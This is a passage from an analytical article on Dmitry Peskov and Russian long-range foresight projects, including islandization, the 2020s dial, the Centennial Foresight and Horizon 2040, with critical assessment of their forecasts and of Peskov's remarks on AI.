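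The model lists widespread adoption of AI among the "keys" to technology that a state must hold, together with basic science, education, standards and new materials. In the overall diagram, AI is the "driver" of the digital services group, one of nine, and "strong AI" has its own entry. AI is also part of the digitalisation score for every other technology, so a country with weak AI would lose points in chemistry or engine-building too. This makes sense if AI does become essential in those industries, but it also means that one weakness can lower scores across the whole model.

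The space map includes neural networks that train in orbit and AI that processes data on board satellites. The drone map includes AI on the aircraft and on the ground, as well as neuromorphic processors, which are chips whose design imitates nerve cells.

The drone map covers both civilian and military uses. It includes regional networks of drone operators, a library of ways to use drones, "friend or foe" identification, jamming, and small drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. Both sides use these cable-controlled drones in Ukraine because jammers cannot cut the link. For a company such as Future Lab, this mix of civilian and military uses is a realistic picture of the industry.

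The intended result is a roadmap for 2025–2030 that the government would write with leading companies. The compilers propose technology exchanges, joint development programmes and cooperation on "worldviews" with foreign partners. They want an equal partnership but also want Russian solutions to shape international standards, which partners might see as unequal.

### Posts in late 2026 and sanctions

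Peskov was still special representative on 17 July 2026, when Vesti gave both his titles in its report on his speech in Moscow. The last confirmed date for his post at the ASI division is 14 June 2023, in Bagandov's caption. He may still have held all three posts in December 2026, but nothing confirms that he held them all after Chernyshenko took over digital policy.

It is also unconfirmed whether any government has imposed sanctions on him or on ASI. The best-known sanctions listings for a "Dmitry Peskov" refer to the press secretary, whom the European Union listed on 28 February 2022 and the United States on 3 March.

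## His forecasts and what they say about artificial intelligence

Peskov led two long-range forecasts with Andrei Bezrukov and Pavel Luksha. The Foresight of the 2020s runs to 2035, and the Centennial Foresight to 2121. Bezrukov is a retired colonel of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service who teaches at MGIMO. Luksha is a professor at the Skolkovo business school in Moscow and works on the future of education. Dozens of other people contributed, so an entry in either forecast is a group's view and not necessarily Peskov's own.

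### How the forecasters made the 2020s map

Russian forecasters drew the map in February and March 2020, according to *Лидеры форсайта* ("Foresight Leaders"), a bilingual summary of both projects. The map covers geopolitics, society and culture, and technology. The forecasters first presented it publicly at the "Strong Ideas for a New Time" forum that year.

Slides by Peskov, Bezrukov and Luksha, titled *Форсайт 20-х* ("Foresight of the 20s"), set out the method, roughly as follows:

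1. The team collected about 50 forecasts for the decade from experts around the world. It added forecasts by the co-authors and their research groups, including a second NTI foresight and a study of future skills.
2. It placed the expected events on a timeline from 2020 to 2035.
3. It rated the probability and impact of each event as low, medium or high.
4. It scored each event's effect on the world economy, from +1 for growth to −1 for decline, and on the global order, from +1 for stability to −1 for chaos.
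5. It put the events on a round chart, the "dial", according to their dates and scores. Larger circles apparently mean greater impact, and paler ones lower probability.
6. It also marked opportunities and threats on a map of the world.

More than 2,000 people from Russia and 49 other countries took part in the co-authors' earlier studies. They had not rated the map's events, so their number is little evidence of the map's quality.

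The ratings are also too coarse to score properly. An expert who gives an event a 5% chance and one who gives it 25% might both call it "low". In *How Russia Does Foresight* (2021), Monaghan notes that Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* received a positive review in Russia. Tetlock recommends numerical probabilities that someone can later check against events, but the dial doesn't give any.

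The summary dates the map to February and March 2020, but the slides date the experts' forecasts to the spring and summer, so it is unclear when the forecasters finished it. Entries such as "immunity passports" and global security protocols during a pandemic would be impressive predictions from February 2020, but much less so from that summer, when governments were already debating them.

The dial has four scenarios. *Infographics* (2025), an English-language collection of diagrams on Peskov's forecasts and the NTI, calls them "half life period", "islands", "new left-wing nationalism" and "green post-capitalism". It marks one path as the most probable and another as the most desirable for Russia. The exact sequence of the scenarios is unconfirmed. "Half life" is a term from radioactive decay, so the "half life period" presumably describes the old order breaking down before the islands form.

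### Islandization

Islandization is the forecast that the world economy will split into a few large blocs, each with its own technology. Several entries on the 2020s map describe steps towards this split, in which countries make technical standards national, bring food and medicine production home, and abandon the 20th-century security system.

Bezrukov made a fuller argument at the St Petersburg economic forum on 15 June 2023, in a session that Peskov moderated. The transcript is in ASI's *Горизонт 2040* ("Horizon 2040"). Bezrukov said the global economy had developed around a technological cycle that was now ending. New technologies would let some countries pull ahead, and the old leaders would fight to keep their position, as he believes Britain and France did in 1914. Each contender would defend a market with its own finance, reserve currency and resources.

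The borders between these blocs would follow technical standards and platforms. Bezrukov put Amazon and Cisco on one side and Alibaba and Huawei on the other. The blocs would still trade ordinary goods but keep major scientific discoveries to themselves. He thought Russia was too small to compete alone and wanted it to build a bloc with the other BRICS countries, which were then Brazil, India, China and South Africa.

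The world map in *Infographics* gives a probability for each of five numbered islands: 90% each for Islands 1 and 2, 30% each for Islands 3 and 4, and 10% for Island 5. These add up to 250%, so they are separate estimates rather than shares of one outcome, and they imply that 2.5 islands will form on average. The chance that Islands 1 and 2 both form is at least 80%. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them form is under 1%.

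It is unconfirmed which probability belongs to which bloc. In 2023 Bezrukov said that the "Anglo-Saxon" and Chinese worlds were already pulling ahead, so they are probably the two blocs given a 90% chance. If so, the forecasters gave a Russian-led island at most a 30% chance.

Yet the first of their seven "challenges" for Russia is to build a bloc of 500 million people. Russia has fewer than 150 million, and all the former Soviet republics together have about 300 million, so the bloc would need at least one large partner outside the region. The forecasters wanted to attract partners with "open code", meaning that no member would depend on a single supplier.

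They also hope Russia will export food, clean energy and security, and open a road from Shanghai to Paris. The road fits badly with islandization, because it would earn money only if goods moved freely between the blocs.

The idea was close to what Russian officials already thought. According to Monaghan, the secretary of Russia's Security Council had outlined four scenarios for world affairs up to 2035, including a two-power world and stronger regional groupings. Monaghan also found that Russian experts broadly agreed the world was entering a long period of conflict, though agreement among people from the same circles is weak evidence that they are right.

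Events since 2020 support part of the forecast. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and sanctions have cut Russia off from much Western technology. But Russia has not become a technological island. The NTI's report for 2022 described a critical dependence on foreign products. The forecasters also did not say how far trade or shared technology would have to fall for the world to count as divided, so they could claim success in almost any world with both trade and rivalry.

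Peskov's remarks at the 2023 session were more cautious than Bezrukov's. He asked whether the new "iron curtain" would turn out to be a makeshift structure by 2040, and said Russia would not achieve sovereignty within 20 years.

### Testing the predictions

The slides give three events dated 2023 as examples of how the dial works:

| Event | Probability and impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The EU breaks up and the euro ends | Low probability, high impact | It did not happen. Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023 and Bulgaria in January 2026. |
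| "Digital-healthism" and new eugenics | Low probability, medium impact | Partly, on a loose reading. American companies sell genetic scores to help parents choose embryos, but this is a small market. |
| "Full-cycle contracts" | Medium probability, medium impact | Unclear. The phrase probably means contracts that cover a product from supply to disposal, and train makers had similar ones before 2020. |

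The forecasters thought the EU was unlikely to break up, and it has survived. This is only a minor success, because most experts would have said the same. The other two events are described too vaguely to count as hits or misses.

The English map gives no clear year for the "transition to mass automation" of the economy, so the forecast could come true at any time up to 2035. The direction looks correct in late 2026, but the map sets no threshold for mass automation, such as a share of jobs or working hours. It also includes job guarantees and universal basic income but does not make clear whether automation would cause governments to adopt them.

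The entry on digital control is a question: "Technological oppression or digital democracy?" Because it names both outcomes, it cannot be proved wrong. Russia's restrictions on social networks and messaging services since 2022 point towards oppression.

Some entries without a clear year are easier to check. The forecasters expected Japan to rearm, and in December 2022 its government announced a large increase in defence spending. They also expected the United States to wipe out student debt. President Joe Biden tried to cancel a large part of it in 2022, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2023.

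The English map appears to have no entry specifically for AI. The closest entries cover automation, digital control, and a new "League of Nations" that would supervise biological and digital technology. This is a serious gap in a technology forecast for 2020–2035, although the forecasters drew the map more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and many others also missed language models.

### The Centennial Foresight

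The second forecast looks ahead to 2121. More than 60 Russian and foreign experts worked on it in Veliky Novgorod from 21 to 27 July 2021, during that year's Archipelago intensive. They aimed to separate desirable futures from undesirable ones, and possible futures from impossible ones. They wrote that they had "no way of predicting future events a hundred years" ahead.

They expected growing turbulence to lead to a period of revolutions, wars and social catastrophes. Meanwhile, small groups would try out a new way of life, which would spread from the 2030s to the 2050s and later become dominant.

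The experts identified four responses to a threat, which depend on whether people change themselves, their surroundings, both or neither:

| | Leave the surroundings as they are | Change the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay as you are** | Denial | Confrontation |
| **Change yourself** | Acceptance | Transformation |

For example, a town that expects floods could hope the problem goes away (denial), build a wall (confrontation), get used to living with water (acceptance), or redesign both its streets and its way of life (transformation). The experts called transformation the most comprehensive strategy. The scheme is useful for showing that there are very different ways to act, but it doesn't help compare their costs or decide when a wall would be enough.

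They also proposed ten long-term priorities for Russia. Several would use its land and resources: protecting and profiting from its natural wealth, taking an active part in the energy transition, and supplying food to regions in crisis. Another was to become the world leader in responding to disasters. Others were health, lifelong education and a network of small experimental settlements whose residents would live in cooperation with nature.

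### The forecast's warnings about AI

The summary of the Centennial Foresight lists "hostile artificial intelligence" among the greatest risks of the 21st century, along with the climate crisis and global cyber warfare. It warns that these could have worse consequences than anything humanity has faced.

The diagrams in *Infographics* include two more specific dangers. One is an error by an AI that controls weapons of mass destruction. Such an AI need not be hostile or even very capable, since a false alarm could be enough. The other is the "application of lethal technologies under AI control", which suggests that people would choose to use such weapons.

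The experts did not explain how an AI would become hostile, who would put one in charge of such weapons or what kind of error they had in mind. They also did not give clear dates for the AI dangers. They said more generally that people created most of the century's threats through their way of life.

Their remedies are equally general. They argued that countries could not meet the century's challenges mainly through national decisions and would need treaties and alliances. This is sensible for AI-controlled weapons, because no country can protect itself from another's mistake. But none of the ten priorities for Russia deals directly with AI safety or military AI, which is odd if hostile AI is one of the century's greatest dangers. The closest are disaster response and a strategic dialogue about the future.

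The forecast also contains an item on "the rights of post-human subjects". The experts did not define these subjects, who might be AI systems, people with altered bodies or minds, or both. The phrase suggests they at least considered rights for beings other than ordinary humans, but it does not show which rights they had in mind or who would grant them.

The forecast's warnings are compatible with Peskov's 2020 estimate that AI was at least 70 years from rivalling humans. The forecast runs to 2121, and an AI could cause a disaster without matching people in general ability. But his estimate looks far too long in 2026, when AI already rivals specialists in several fields. It is also hard to reconcile with the technological sovereignty work from the NTI's circle. A May 2024 edition of the "periodic table" of technologies includes artificial general intelligence, and its timescale for technologies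 to mature ends in 2050.

### Horizon 2040

ASI and the Russian Export Center, a state body that supports exporters, started Horizon 2040 in November 2022. They asked what kind of country Russia could be in 2040 and what the world could look like by then. More than 130 experts took part in ten working groups on subjects such as population, energy, food and technology.

Each group had a leader, who wrote the main report, and at least one "counter-speaker", who gave a different or additional view. Other members could add their own essays. This format improves on the 2020s dial, where each event has a single rating and readers cannot see who disagreed.

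Peskov's clearest contribution to the project, which he did not lead, was moderating the session of 15 June 2023. There he questioned Bezrukov, the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin and Alexey Chadaev, who runs an institute on parliamentary government. A photo caption by Kireev (2023), in *Horizon-2040*, confirms that Peskov attended as special representative. It also lists him as chairman of the council of the NTI Foundation, so he did hold that post by mid-2023.

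### Peskov's own statements about AI

Peskov's confirmed statements on AI from 2023 to 2026 are few, and the main ones come from two events. His views on AI and jobs, AI law, and loss of control over AI are unconfirmed.

At the 2023 session he argued that no AI model works with meanings. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn these into numbers, so he described an AI's answer as "digital, not semantic". He connected this with a broader complaint that the West measures everything in numbers, from economic growth to big data, and asked what Russia could use instead.

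He was right that language models turn text into tokens and numbers, and some linguists share his conclusion. But that conclusion does not follow from the use of numbers alone. During training, a model adjusts its numbers so that words with related uses have related values, which can capture much of what the words mean. A brain works with electrical and chemical signals, yet few people would conclude from this that it cannot deal with meaning.

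Chadaev disagreed with the complaint about numbers. In his view, they describe the world very precisely but always leave something out, and ordinary language is richer. He thought real sovereignty would come from connecting the two, for example by programming in Russian. Dugin was much more pessimistic and equated AI with total control over people's minds. He wanted Russia to create its own system of measurement, based on "land" and "empire". Peskov did not defend his claim about language models against either man. He said he had noted down a new formula for judging business projects, "risk, profit, empire".

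It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since a moderator may exaggerate to keep a discussion going. Elsewhere in the session he challenged Dugin's distrust of Western science, pointing out that Russia had sent many students to German universities in the 19th century and that much of its scientific progress came from this. He also summed up the panel's view that people may use gadgets but must not love them.

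Later he asked what kind of border would separate Russia from the West in 2040. He suggested that people might live on one side and "non-people" on the other, because a post-human is by definition not human. The Russian word he used, *nelyud*, can also mean a monster. His suggestion is in some tension with the Centennial Foresight's item on post-human rights, though Peskov was asking a question and the item was a group's work. Chadaev replied that Russia was on the side of *Homo sapiens* and described the conflict as "people against robots".

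By July 2026 Peskov was more concerned with who could use AI. In a speech in Moscow, he accused the American and Chinese governments of creating a new caste system. Vesti reported that he also said in the speech that society should use AI to strengthen people, not to replace them or simplify their thinking.

The caste argument is partly persuasive. If the best models greatly increase what people can do, those without access will fall behind, and schools cannot fully make up for that. The argument also suits Russia, which would gain from access to American and Chinese models. The main objection is that free access would help criminals and hostile armies as well as students. The Centennial Foresight's own warnings about lethal AI are a reason to limit some access, and Vesti's report includes no answer from Peskov to this objection.
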